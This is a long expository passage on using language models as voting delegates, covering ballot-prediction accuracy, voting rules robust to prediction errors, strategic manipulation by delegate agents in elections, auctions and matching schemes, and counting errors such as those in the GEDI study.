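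Majumdar and colleagues also checked whether voters stayed consistent when the ballot format changed, for example from naming one project to sharing out points. Human consistency averaged 97.1 per cent, against 71 to 76 per cent for the four language models with reported figures. The human figure is high partly because people in the Aarau vote filled in only a points ballot, and the researchers derived the other ballots from it by taking the project with the most points, or every project with any points. Yang and colleagues collected separate human votes in each format, and found a smaller gap between humans and GPT-4. The average tau between the overall rankings from different formats was 0.81 for students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2.

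### Equal shares, and why results matched better than ballots

The models did much better at reproducing the winning projects in Aarau than at reproducing individual voters' ballots. Errors by individual models can cancel out, and a list of winners contains less detail to get wrong. The voting rule also had a large effect.

The usual greedy rule in participatory budgeting funds the project with the most votes, then the next one that fits the remaining budget, and so on. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters. A project's supporters pay for it out of their shares, and it wins only if they can afford it.

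Suppose ten voters have 1,000 francs to spend, or 100 francs each. Six approve project A, and five of those six also approve B. The other four approve only C. Now suppose delegates vote on their behalf, and two of the delegates for B's supporters leave B off their ballots.

| Project | Cost | Approvals from voters | Approvals from delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 francs | 6 | 6 |
| B | 500 francs | 5 | 3 |
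| C | 300 francs | 4 | 4 |

With the voters' own ballots, the greedy rule funds A and B, which leaves too little for C. The group of six gets both projects and the group of four gets nothing. Under equal shares, A's six supporters pay 80 francs each. B's supporters then have 20 francs each, which is far too little. C's four supporters pay 75 francs each, so A and C win. (That leaves 220 francs, and a real scheme needs a further rule for leftover money.)

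With the delegates' ballots, C overtakes B, so the two mistakes change the greedy rule's result to A and C. Equal shares still funds A and C, but other mistakes could change its result. C could lose one of its four supporters and still win, because three people can just afford it, but it would fail if it lost two.

In Aarau, the results from model ballots matched 69.9 per cent of those from human ballots on average under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, which was 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes a match easier. When Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8 per cent.

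One explanation for the result is that cheap projects need little support, so they keep winning even when the ballots change or different people vote. In Aarau, 84 per cent of the winners under the method of equal shares still won when 80 per cent of voters were removed.

This makes equal shares a sensible choice if some ballots are likely to be wrong. It also makes a high match between the funded projects weaker evidence that the delegates voted accurately. A rule that always funded the same projects would produce a perfect match even if every delegate voted at random. The individual match in the actual vote was only 5.7 per cent, so someone in Aarau who wanted a particular football pitch upgraded could not rely on a delegate to vote for it.

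### Standing in for people who stay away

Majumdar and colleagues make their strongest case for delegates in votes with low turnout. When some people don't vote, the result may differ from what full turnout would have produced. Moderately accurate delegates voting in their place could reduce that difference, though the people's own votes would be better.

To test this, they used survey answers to identify Aarau voters who resembled likely abstainers because they had weak digital skills, low political engagement or little trust in institutions. They removed these voters' ballots and counted again, then added model ballots in their place and measured how much of the lost match with the full result was recovered. For example, if removing the voters lowers the match to 80 per cent and adding model ballots raises it to 90, the model ballots have recovered half of the loss.

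Delegates recovered more when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced randomly chosen voters. The difference was largest, up to 50 per cent under equal shares, when delegates replaced 94 of 126 voters with low engagement. Delegates for likely abstainers mostly restored projects that had wrongly dropped out, while delegates for random voters mostly removed projects that had wrongly got in. On average, replacing likely abstainers corrected only 0.71 more projects under equal shares and 0.47 more under the greedy rule.

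All 252 people in the test had voted and completed two surveys, so even the "low engagement" group was unusually willing to take part. The models also had survey answers showing what kinds of project each person liked. A city would seldom have that information about residents who don't respond to its letters, and a delegate without it would be less accurate.

Majumdar and colleagues limit their case for delegates to people who want to vote but face some barrier, and exclude those who abstain on purpose. They would like delegates to be temporary and to become unnecessary as people return to voting.

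### Newer models and fuller profiles

The models in the Aarau study, which include GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are old by the standards of late 2026. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same three US elections. Individual accuracy was again near 85 per cent. The voter descriptions differed from those in the earlier study, so this does not show that models have stopped improving at the task. Much of the remaining error may come from facts missing from the prompt, which a stronger model cannot recover.

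Qi and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the errors were distributed across groups. For each group, they compared the share the model predicted would vote Democratic with the share that reported doing so. The gap reached 10 points or more for some groups, even though overall accuracy was near 85 per cent. Such gaps arise when most of the errors within a group favour the same party. If 14 of 15 wrong predictions among 100 voters favour one party, its predicted share is 13 points too high.

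Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer does not fix this, because a mistake the model makes every time will also be the majority answer. Telling the model to be fair did not help either, and could double the error for a group. Removing traits from the description worked better in some cases. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42 per cent with Claude and 22 per cent with Llama, and removing education cut the largest error for an education group by 64 per cent with Claude. The models seem to have relied too heavily on those traits. But removing race raised the average group error by more than 40 per cent, so hiding sensitive traits is not a safe general rule.

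There is some evidence that models predict a person's answers better when given more information about that person. People do not always give the same answer twice, so some researchers ask participants the same questions again two weeks later and divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 1 means that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models scored 0.83 on questions from a major US social survey when given an interview with the person, 0.86 when given both an interview and survey answers, and 0.74 when given only demographic facts. The score fell to 0.66 on economic games, where people make choices about money instead of stating opinions. A ballot on how to spend a budget may be more like these games than like an opinion survey.

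A model can also be trained on people's past choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* trained six models to predict which of two policy proposals a Brazilian participant would prefer, and compared them with a simple rule based only on whether the participant was on the left or the right. The models predicted better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and proposals from Lula's programme, every model was at least 80 per cent accurate, against 71 per cent for the rule. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do because it uses only political orientation.

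That comparison with a simple rule is valuable because a model can be accurate on average without predicting how individuals differ. If most people score near the middle on a personality test, a model that predicts the middle for everybody will have a low average error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes this problem in personality questionnaires, where the models' answers in many set-ups stayed close to what is typical of the population or to the models' own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. A delegate like this serves people with unusual views worst, and they may have the most to lose from a typical ballot.

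### Voting rules that tolerate bad predictions

A designer who expects some errors in predicted ballots can look for a voting rule that tolerates them. Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied this problem in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), before language models were good enough to vote. In a virtual democracy, a system learns each person's preferences from examples, predicts how they would vote on a new question, and counts the predicted ballots.

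They were building such a system for a non-profit that must decide which organisation gets each donation of food. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, using details such as how far away each one was and when it had last received food. From these answers, a program learned to predict how each voter would rank hundreds of recipients. It predicted about 90 per cent of pairs correctly.

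Kahng and colleagues assumed that a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Its probability is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of wrongly ordered pairs and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Predictions are nearly always right when φ is close to 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1. If two options are next to each other in a voter's true ranking, the probability of predicting their order correctly is 1/(1 + φ), and errors are much less likely for options that are far apart.

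They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option's true average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse the two options' order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that rules based on pairwise majorities, including Copeland's, can fail even when the true majorities are large.

Suppose 100 voters rank ten options. Fifty-five put A first and B second, while 45 put B first and A last. A beats B and every other option by 55 to 45, so A wins under Copeland's rule. If a model predicts these ballots but swaps neighbouring options 20 per cent of the time, about 11 of the 55 predicted ballots that should favour A will put B above A. Almost none of the other 45 will change which of the two ranks higher, because A and B are at opposite ends of the ranking. B then beats A by about 56 to 44 and wins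 the election.

The prediction errors do not change the Borda count's winner, because swapping neighbours on a ballot changes each of their scores by only one point. B wins with the true ballots too, by 845 points to 495. But a majority of voters prefer A to B, so someone who thinks that a majority should prevail would not accept this result just because it is stable.

Such cases may also be uncommon. In simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) found that small changes to the ballots were least likely to change the winner under Copeland's rule and the Borda count, and most likely to under plurality. This gives a designer working with predicted ballots good reason to avoid plurality, but less reason to prefer Borda to Copeland.

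The proof for Borda assumes that voters' errors are random and independent of each other. One language model voting for thousands of people can easily break that assumption, as it did for some groups in the US elections. If a model wrongly puts B above A for most members of a group, adding more members makes the mistake more certain to affect the result.

### Delegates that deliberate

In practice, a delegate may have to speak for someone on a question the two have never discussed. *Habermolt* offers some evidence from a working platform with 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it uses in every discussion it joins. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the proposed statements. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which, like Copeland's rule, relies on pairwise majorities. The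 winning statement becomes the group's position.

Agents can join discussions without asking their users, relying on notes instead, and the opinions they write this way are more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means the same, opinions written from notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Similarity does not prove that agents misrepresent their users, since people who use a platform like this may really agree, but such agreement would not explain why opinions differ more after an interview.

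Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does in future, so if the same mistake is in ten earlier discussions, the user has to find and fix each one.

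People may still like being represented by a model. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, with 746 participants in the United States. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when the person discussed the budget directly with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed the person and then joined the discussion for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.

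Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent fits the results of one satisfaction questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the direct comparison between the three methods and 40 per cent for ratings given during the discussions. All of these figures measure how people felt, not whether their agents argued for what they wanted. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

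Discussion also changes people's minds. Participants reallocated an average of 15.4 per cent of the budget after taking part directly, and 13.9 per cent after an agent took part for them. A delegate that works from an interview can therefore represent a person's initial views accurately but not the views they would have reached by the end of the discussion.

Two people with the same views may also have unequal influence. In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. They randomly varied each agent's instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group splits it equally, 20 per cent of the money is in the wrong place, so the match is 80 out of 100.

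Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the desired percentages also helped, and stating them honestly worked better than exaggerating. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had the least. Arguing with logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

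Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the budget after reading these discussions, instead of a fixed formula counting ballots, so the results may partly reflect what influences that model. A fixed voting rule counts a long ballot the same as a short one, but when a model is the aggregator, a person who knows how to instruct an agent can get more than an equal say. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not yet tested whether that would make people's influence more equal.

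## When a model votes strategically

When Anthis and colleagues had agents argue over a budget, honestly stating what a person wanted worked better than exaggerating it. Under a fixed voting rule, however, voters sometimes get a better result from a ballot that misstates their preferences, so anyone who sets up a delegate has to decide whether the delegate may submit such a ballot.

### A false ballot that wins

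Suppose five voters choose among four options by the Borda count, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Four of them submit these rankings:

- B, A, C, D
- B, A, D, C
- A, B, C, D
- D, C, B, A

So far B has 9 points, A has 7, and C and D have 4 each. The fifth ballot comes from a delegate whose owner prefers A, then B, then C, then D. Here are three of the 24 rankings it could submit:

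| Delegate's ballot | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (sincere) | 10 | 11 | 5 | 4 | B wins |
| A, C, B, D | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | A and B tie |
| A, C, D, B | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | A wins |

All three ballots give A the maximum of 3 points, so the delegate can help A further only by giving fewer points to B. The ballot A, C, D, B puts the owner's second choice below two options the owner likes less. This is often risky, but here neither C nor D can get more than 7 points.

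Moving B down just one place produces a tie. If alphabetical order breaks the tie, A wins and the owner gains as much as from the more extreme ballot. If reverse alphabetical order breaks it, B wins and the owner gains nothing.

Let *f* be the voting rule, *P* the other voters' ballots, *s* the voter's sincere ballot and *q* some other valid ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define *q* as a profitable manipulation if the voter truly prefers *f*(*q*, *P*) to *f*(*s*, *P*). In the example, *f*(*s*, *P*) is B, and *f*(*q*, *P*) is A when *q* is the ballot A, C, D, B.

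When a rule breaks ties by lot, the two results may be lotteries. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) then compares the average value to the voter of the tied options. By this definition the ballot A, C, B, D is profitable too, because it replaces a certain win for B with an even chance of A or B.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Switching to another voting rule would not solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a rule will give some voter a profitable manipulation, for at least one set of ballots, if it meets four conditions:

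- Voters may have, and submit, any ranking of the options.
- The same ballots always produce the same single winner.
- At least three options can win, given the right ballots.
- No voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

Plurality, the Borda count, the instant runoff and Copeland's rule all meet these conditions once they include a fixed order for breaking ties.

Without one of the conditions, voting honestly can be the best strategy for everyone. With two options and majority rule, voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win. Honesty is also best when the group draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, though few groups would want to decide anything important that way. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so voters do best by naming their real favourite.

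Limiting the preferences that voters can have is more useful in practice. Suppose five committee members favour budgets of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 francs. Each wants the result as close as possible to their own figure, and the committee adopts the middle figure, 30,000. The member who wants 40,000 gains nothing by asking for 90,000, because the middle figure would still be 30,000. Asking for less than 30,000 would lower the result. If the committee took the average instead, asking for 90,000 would raise the result from 30,000 to the 40,000 they want.

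The theorem guarantees that in some situations a voter can gain by voting insincerely, but those situations could still be rare. If the other four voters all put B first, for example, the fifth cannot stop B from winning under plurality. Holliday and colleagues point out that one voter among thousands can almost never change the result, so manipulation by a single voter matters most in small bodies such as committees and boards. Many panels of models are about that size.

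### A benchmark still waiting for models

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether a language model can find these ballots. Each test election has five voters and three, four or five options. The model receives a set of preferences to represent, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and it returns a ballot. A program then recounts the election with every ballot the model could have submitted, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved options. This search finds every profitable manipulation, so nobody has to judge whether the model's reasoning sounds strategic.

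The benchmark has 600 elections, 40 for each combination of the three sizes and five voting rules (plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and Copeland). The researchers drew rankings at random until half the elections in each group offered a profitable manipulation. The benchmark therefore tests both whether a model can find a profitable manipulation and whether it votes sincerely when there is none. Because the researchers fixed the share at half, the benchmark can't show how often voters in real elections would have the opportunity to manipulate.

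Every election comes with four prompts. The first asks for a ballot that follows the model's true preferences, and the second adds a reminder that honest voting is important. The third allows any valid ballot and sets the goal of getting the best possible winner. The fourth casts the model as an expert in social choice and asks for the most effective ballot. If a model votes sincerely when asked to and manipulates well when given the goal of getting the best winner, it can vote strategically and follows the instruction. A model that votes sincerely under all four prompts may be unable to find a more effective ballot.

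The scoring keeps different kinds of behaviour apart. When a profitable manipulation exists, a model can succeed, or it can depart from the sincere ballot without improving the result. When none exists, any departure counts as needless. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculated what three simple voters would score:

| Voter | Successful manipulation | Failed manipulation | Needless manipulation |
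|---|---|---|---|
| Always sincere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Exhaustive search | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Random ballots succeed this often because many different rankings elect the same candidate. In the Borda example above, six of the 24 possible rankings elect A if ties are broken alphabetically. The random success rate ranges from 12.8 per cent under Borda to 29.9 per cent under the instant runoff, so a model that succeeded in a quarter of the instant runoffs would be doing worse than chance.

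Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to collect 9,600 answers from four models, but they report no results for any language model, and searches found no later run.

Anyone who runs the plan may want to adjust two details. The needless rate counts every departure from the sincere ballot, including harmless ones. Under plurality, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B have the same effect, yet a model that mixed up its last two places would be counted as manipulating. The 92.8 per cent rate for random ballots is the chance of picking any ballot other than the sincere one. The plan also limits each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and asks for the ballot alone, which leaves little room for a model that works better when it writes out its reasoning.

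### Auctions where honesty is the best policy

Without those results, the closest evidence comes from auctions and matching schemes, where, as in voting, participants report what they want and a fixed rule turns the reports into a result. Some of these rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can ever gain by misreporting what they want. The theorem doesn't apply to them because people care only about part of the outcome, such as what they receive and pay, which limits the preferences they can have.

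A second-price auction is the standard example of a system that gives people no reason to misstate their preferences. Everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth $30 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $20, bids of $25 and $30 both win at a price of $20, so bidding low saves nothing. If the best rival bid is $27, a bid of $25 loses an item that the bidder could have won at a gain of $3. A bid of $35 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $30 and $35, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth. Bidding $30 is therefore never worse than any other bid, and a model that bids a different amount has made a mistake.

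Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The four older models they tested all bid too low on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. People tend to bid too high, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports the same contrast.

The models' written plans help to explain this. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o carried this strategy over to second-price auctions, stating an intention to bid low in 68 per cent of its plans for them, compared with 66 per cent for auctions where winners pay their own bids.

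Zhu and colleagues reduced these errors with a sentence or two of instruction. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss cut it to $1.29. But asking them to think about what their rivals would bid raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling a delegate to outwit the other voters may therefore produce worse results than explaining the voting rule clearly.

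Four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had much less trouble, with an average error of 3 cents under the ordinary description of the rules. Under a reworded description, Claude Sonnet 5 calculated the right bid for a different kind of auction and its average error rose to $8.70, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. An observer who saw only the bids might have taken this error for strategy.

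*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in 30 auctions each under a strategy-proof rule. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's was exactly truthful in only one. The bidder who valued the item most still won all 60 auctions, so checking only who won would not have revealed this difference. However, Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always 90, so its perfect score shows consistency on essentially one case. The paper also tested three agents on dividing up five tasks, but they reached agreement in only one of 24 trials, which is too few to show anything about honesty in allocation.

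### Matching schemes where lying can pay

Matching is closer to voting because each participant submits a ranking. For example, three students might apply to three schools, X, Y and Z, that have one place each. Ann prefers X, then Y, then Z. Ben also wants X most, and he has priority over Ann there. Cara wants Y most, but Ann has priority over her there.

Boston's public schools once used the Boston mechanism, in which each school first fills its place from the students who ranked it first, and those decisions are final. Ben gets X, Cara gets Y, and Ann is left with Z. If Ann had falsely ranked Y first, she would have got Y.

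Under deferred acceptance, schools admit students only provisionally until every application is settled. Ann loses X to Ben, applies to Y and displaces Cara. Her honest ranking gets her Y, and no other ranking could get her X. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the students, but not for the schools if they can also misreport their preferences.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five matching schemes using GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent was given everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. The models seldom misreported their preferences when applicants chose in a random order or under deferred acceptance, but they did so far more under the Boston mechanism.

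The researchers also tested a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA). It cancels an applicant's claim to a place if the claim shut someone else out and the applicant then lost the place anyway. This can get some applicants better places, but it also makes some false rankings profitable. For two kinds of market, Hoshino and colleagues could compare the models with people in an earlier experiment:

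| Scheme | Models ranking truthfully | People ranking truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | 87% | about 70% |

Models were more honest than people under both schemes. They were most honest under the scheme where lying never helps, while people were more honest under the other. In a third scheme, top trading cycles, applicants swap priorities with one another. This scheme is also strategy-proof, so lying could not help, but the share of Gemini's rankings that were truthful was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described the same market as school or nursery admissions.

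Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported their preferences tended to get places they preferred to the ones they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even in markets where a lie could have helped. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood a complicated procedure or overthought their strategy.

This comparison is flawed because its baseline is a market in which everyone is honest. When several agents lie at once, one of them may get a better place because of another's lie. To find out whether an agent's own lie helped it, one would have to replace only that agent's ranking with its true one, as the voting benchmark does. The result for the Boston mechanism is plausible, since the theory predicts it, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

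### How hard manipulation is

Even if every reasonable rule lets some voters manipulate the result, designers can hope that finding the right ballot is too difficult. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began the study of this idea in 1989. For some rules, deciding whether a voter can make a chosen option win is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows.

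Computational hardness can protect an election from strategic voting only when there are too many possible ballots to search. A voter can rank *m* options in *m*! ways, or *m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1. Ten options allow about 3.6 million rankings and 20 allow more than two quintillion, but five allow only 120, and a computer can recount a committee's election with each of those almost instantly. A language model that is poor at adding up points can write a program to do the search. Hardness is therefore no obstacle in most of the small elections where a single ballot is most likely to matter.

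NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes the options with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of options can grow. Holliday and colleagues nonetheless trained neural networks that gained by manipulating it in elections with up to six options. With the ordinary Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots doesn't need to search, however many options there are. To help A, the voter puts it first and ranks the rest from fewest points so far to most. In the four-option example, this gives A, C, D, B.

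Lack of information about other ballots is a better defence. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, calculated how many other ballots a voter must know before a manipulation can be safe, meaning that it might help the voter and cannot hurt them. For rules that give fixed points for each place in a ranking, such as plurality and Borda, the number is roughly between *n*/*m* and *n*/2, where *n* is the number of voters and *m* the number of options. With 100 voters and five options, that is about 20 to 50 ballots. Under the Boston mechanism, knowing the rankings of two other participants can be enough. A delegate willing to take risks could manipulate with less information.

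Many online votes make this information public. The DAO agent that Capponi and colleagues tested could look up the votes already cast, and a delegate that votes late can see most of what it needs. Keeping ballots secret until voting closes would remove much of this advantage with few drawbacks, although a delegate might still guess how other delegates running on the same model voted.

Hartman and colleagues also suggest adding to plurality, or any other voting rule, a small chance that the group picks one voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. A voter who named a false favourite would then risk electing that candidate instead of their real favourite. This works better for plurality than for other rules, because naming a false favourite is the only way to manipulate a plurality vote. It would not have deterred the voter who submitted A, C, D, B, because that ballot still ranks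 their real favourite first.

### Which rules resist a partly informed voter

Holliday and colleagues tested what a voter can do with partial information by training more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes. These were small numerical networks, not language models. Each received one voter's preferences and limited information about everyone's preferences, such as which option would win each one-on-one contest, and returned a ranking. The tests covered eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options.

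The Borda count was among the easiest rules to exploit. Networks could manipulate it profitably when they knew only the winner of each one-on-one contest, and smaller networks could learn to do this than was the case for some other rules. Networks had little success manipulating the instant runoff, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain a good deal by doing so. Two less familiar rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the most resistant overall. Minimax elects the option whose worst one-on-one defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in each cycle of majorities and elects whatever is then undefeated.

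The voter's information also made a large difference. In elections with six options, knowing how many first-place votes each option had helped little except under plurality. Under instant runoff, a network that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly could get 30 to 40 per cent of the gain available to a perfectly informed manipulator.

A network that practises on thousands of elections differs from a language model reading about one election for the first time, so the ranking of rules may not carry over exactly. It still gives designers a reason to hesitate over the Borda count, which Borda himself said was "intended for only honest men". In Kahng and colleagues' work on predicted ballots, the Borda count looked like the safer choice because random errors rarely change its winner. Minimax, like Copeland's rule, relies on pairwise majorities, which such errors can reverse. A group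 therefore has grounds to choose Borda if it worries mainly about delegates misjudging their owners, but to avoid it if it worries about them voting strategically on their owners' behalf.

### Whose interests a strategic ballot serves

One argument for allowing strategic ballots is that they can get the owner a better result. In the Borda example, a sincere delegate gets its owner B when a strategic ballot could have got A. People vote strategically too, and few would call it cheating when a supporter of a hopeless candidate votes for the better of the two front-runners. A delegate that is not allowed to do the same leaves its owner worse off than someone who votes in person.

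The other four voters have reason to object, because the delegate's false ballot makes A the winner. Three of the five people in that election prefer B to A, and B would beat every other option one-on-one. When a vote is meant to find a correct answer, strategic voting instead loses information. If models are voting on which of four proofs is sound, and one ranks the second-best proof last to protect its favourite, its ballot misreports its assessment of the other proofs.

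The owner's advantage may also disappear once others copy the trick. Suppose the first three voters in the example use strategic delegates as well, and each delegate puts its owner's favourite first and the main rival last. The ballots are now:

- B, C, D, A
- B, D, C, A
- A, C, D, B
- D, C, B, A
- A, C, D, B

C wins with 9 points, ahead of D with 8, B with 7 and A with 6. Four of the five owners rank C third or last and would have preferred either A or B. The delegates elected C by each voting in a way that can make sense for one voter acting alone.

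Strategic voting can also be unfair to some owners. Hoshino and colleagues cite the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, who pointed out that under the Boston mechanism, families who rank schools honestly lose out to those who rank them strategically. With delegates, people with weaker models could lose out to those with better ones. The two Llama models above differed greatly in how well they followed a simple rule, and in the budget discussions some models won more for their users than others.

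Software might narrow this gap. For a vote on five options, a short free program can find the best ballot as reliably as an expensive model if it has the same information. But giving everyone the program, which solves the fairness problem, also makes results like the win for C more likely.

Strategic ballots also make delegates harder to check. By the pairwise measure that Majumdar and colleagues used in Aarau, the ballot A, C, D, B agrees with its owner's ranking on only four of six pairs. A reviewer would mark it as a poor match, even though it got the owner the result they wanted. A delegate allowed to vote this way should store the owner's real ranking next to the submitted ballot and note why they differ, so that the owner and others can tell a tactic from a mistake.

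On balance, sincere voting is the better default for delegates, but it should be a rule for the whole group, because an owner who adopts it alone only gives up an advantage. Even a shared rule is difficult to enforce, since the ballot doesn't show whether a ranking such as A, C, D, B is honest, and it could be. It is safer to reduce what a delegate can gain from a false ballot by hiding the running tally, using the median proposal when the vote is about how much to spend, and avoiding the Borda count when delegates know how the others will vote.

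## When a model misreads the rule or miscounts the votes

A ballot can misstate its owner's preferences because the model misunderstood what to submit, rather than because it voted strategically. A model can also miscount correct ballots and name the wrong winner. Programs can catch some of these mistakes, which makes them easier to deal with than strategic voting.

### Where the errors occur

Suppose a delegate's owner ranks four options A, B, C, D and finds the first two acceptable. The delegate can make the first three mistakes below, and a model that counts the ballots can make the last two.

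| Error | Example | Can a program catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid ballot | The ranking is A, B, B, D | Yes |
| Valid ballot in the wrong format | Asked which options are acceptable, the model lists all four from best to worst | Not always, because approving all four is allowed |
| Ballot chosen by another rule's logic | In an approval vote, the model approves only A, as if it were voting under plurality | Not from the ballot alone |
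| Wrong count | The model gives A 9 Borda points instead of 10 | Yes, by recounting |
| Wrong tie-break | A and B tie, the fixed order favours B, and the model names A | Yes, if the group set the order beforehand |

In the benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, a ranking is valid if it contains every option exactly once and nothing else. The program that reads the replies accepts options separated by commas or line breaks, or a numbered list. If the model explains itself and then clearly marks a final ballot, the program reads only that ballot. A reply with contradictory final ballots is invalid.

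A format error does the most harm when the ballot still looks valid. If a model ranks the options from worst to best instead of best to worst, the ballot still lists every option once and passes the check, but it gives the most support to the option the owner likes least. One safeguard is to ask the model separately for the owner's favourite and reject the ballot if that option isn't ranked first.

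A ballot can be valid in form even when the model has followed the logic of a different voting rule. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it bid low in second-price auctions. If the owner has already listed the acceptable options, a program can compare the ballot with that list. Otherwise, the best check is to test the model beforehand on elections where the right ballot is known.

### The GEDI study

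Zhao and colleagues measured several of these problems in a 2024 experiment. The strongest of their eight models was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. For each multiple-choice question, ten copies of a model separately ranked the possible answers. Software called GEDI then combined the rankings under several voting rules.

GEDI counted a set of ten ranked ballots only if all ten were valid. On 5,700 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, GPT-4 produced fully valid sets for 98 per cent of questions and Llama 3 8B for 34 per cent. On a harder test with ten options, Llama 3 8B did so for 19 per cent. Individual ballots were valid more often than this, because one invalid ballot disqualified the whole set. If each ballot has a 90 per cent chance of being valid and failures are independent, all ten will be valid only 35 per cent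 of the time.

The researchers also had the copies score each answer, and the answer with the highest total won. For seven of the eight models, this was less accurate on MMLU than a plurality count of the rankings. One possible reason, which Zhao and colleagues did not test, is that copies use the scale differently. If one copy spreads its scores from 1 to 10 and another gives everything a 7 or an 8, the first has far more influence on the total.

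Missing ballots also complicate the comparison. GLM-4 9B produced complete sets of scores for only 332 of the 5,700 questions, against 3,470 for rankings, so its two accuracy figures come from different sets of questions. The largest Qwen model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had few missing ballots of either kind, and their accuracy was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points lower with scores than with rankings.

In the "informed dictator" test, an extra copy of the model read the ten ballots and then gave its own answer. As a check, the researchers also showed it random ballots. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU for four of the models:

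| Model | One voter picked at random | Extra copy reads the ballots | Extra copy reads random ballots | Plurality count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 82.1 | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 | 64.7 | 36.9 | 65.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 61.7 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 64.6 |
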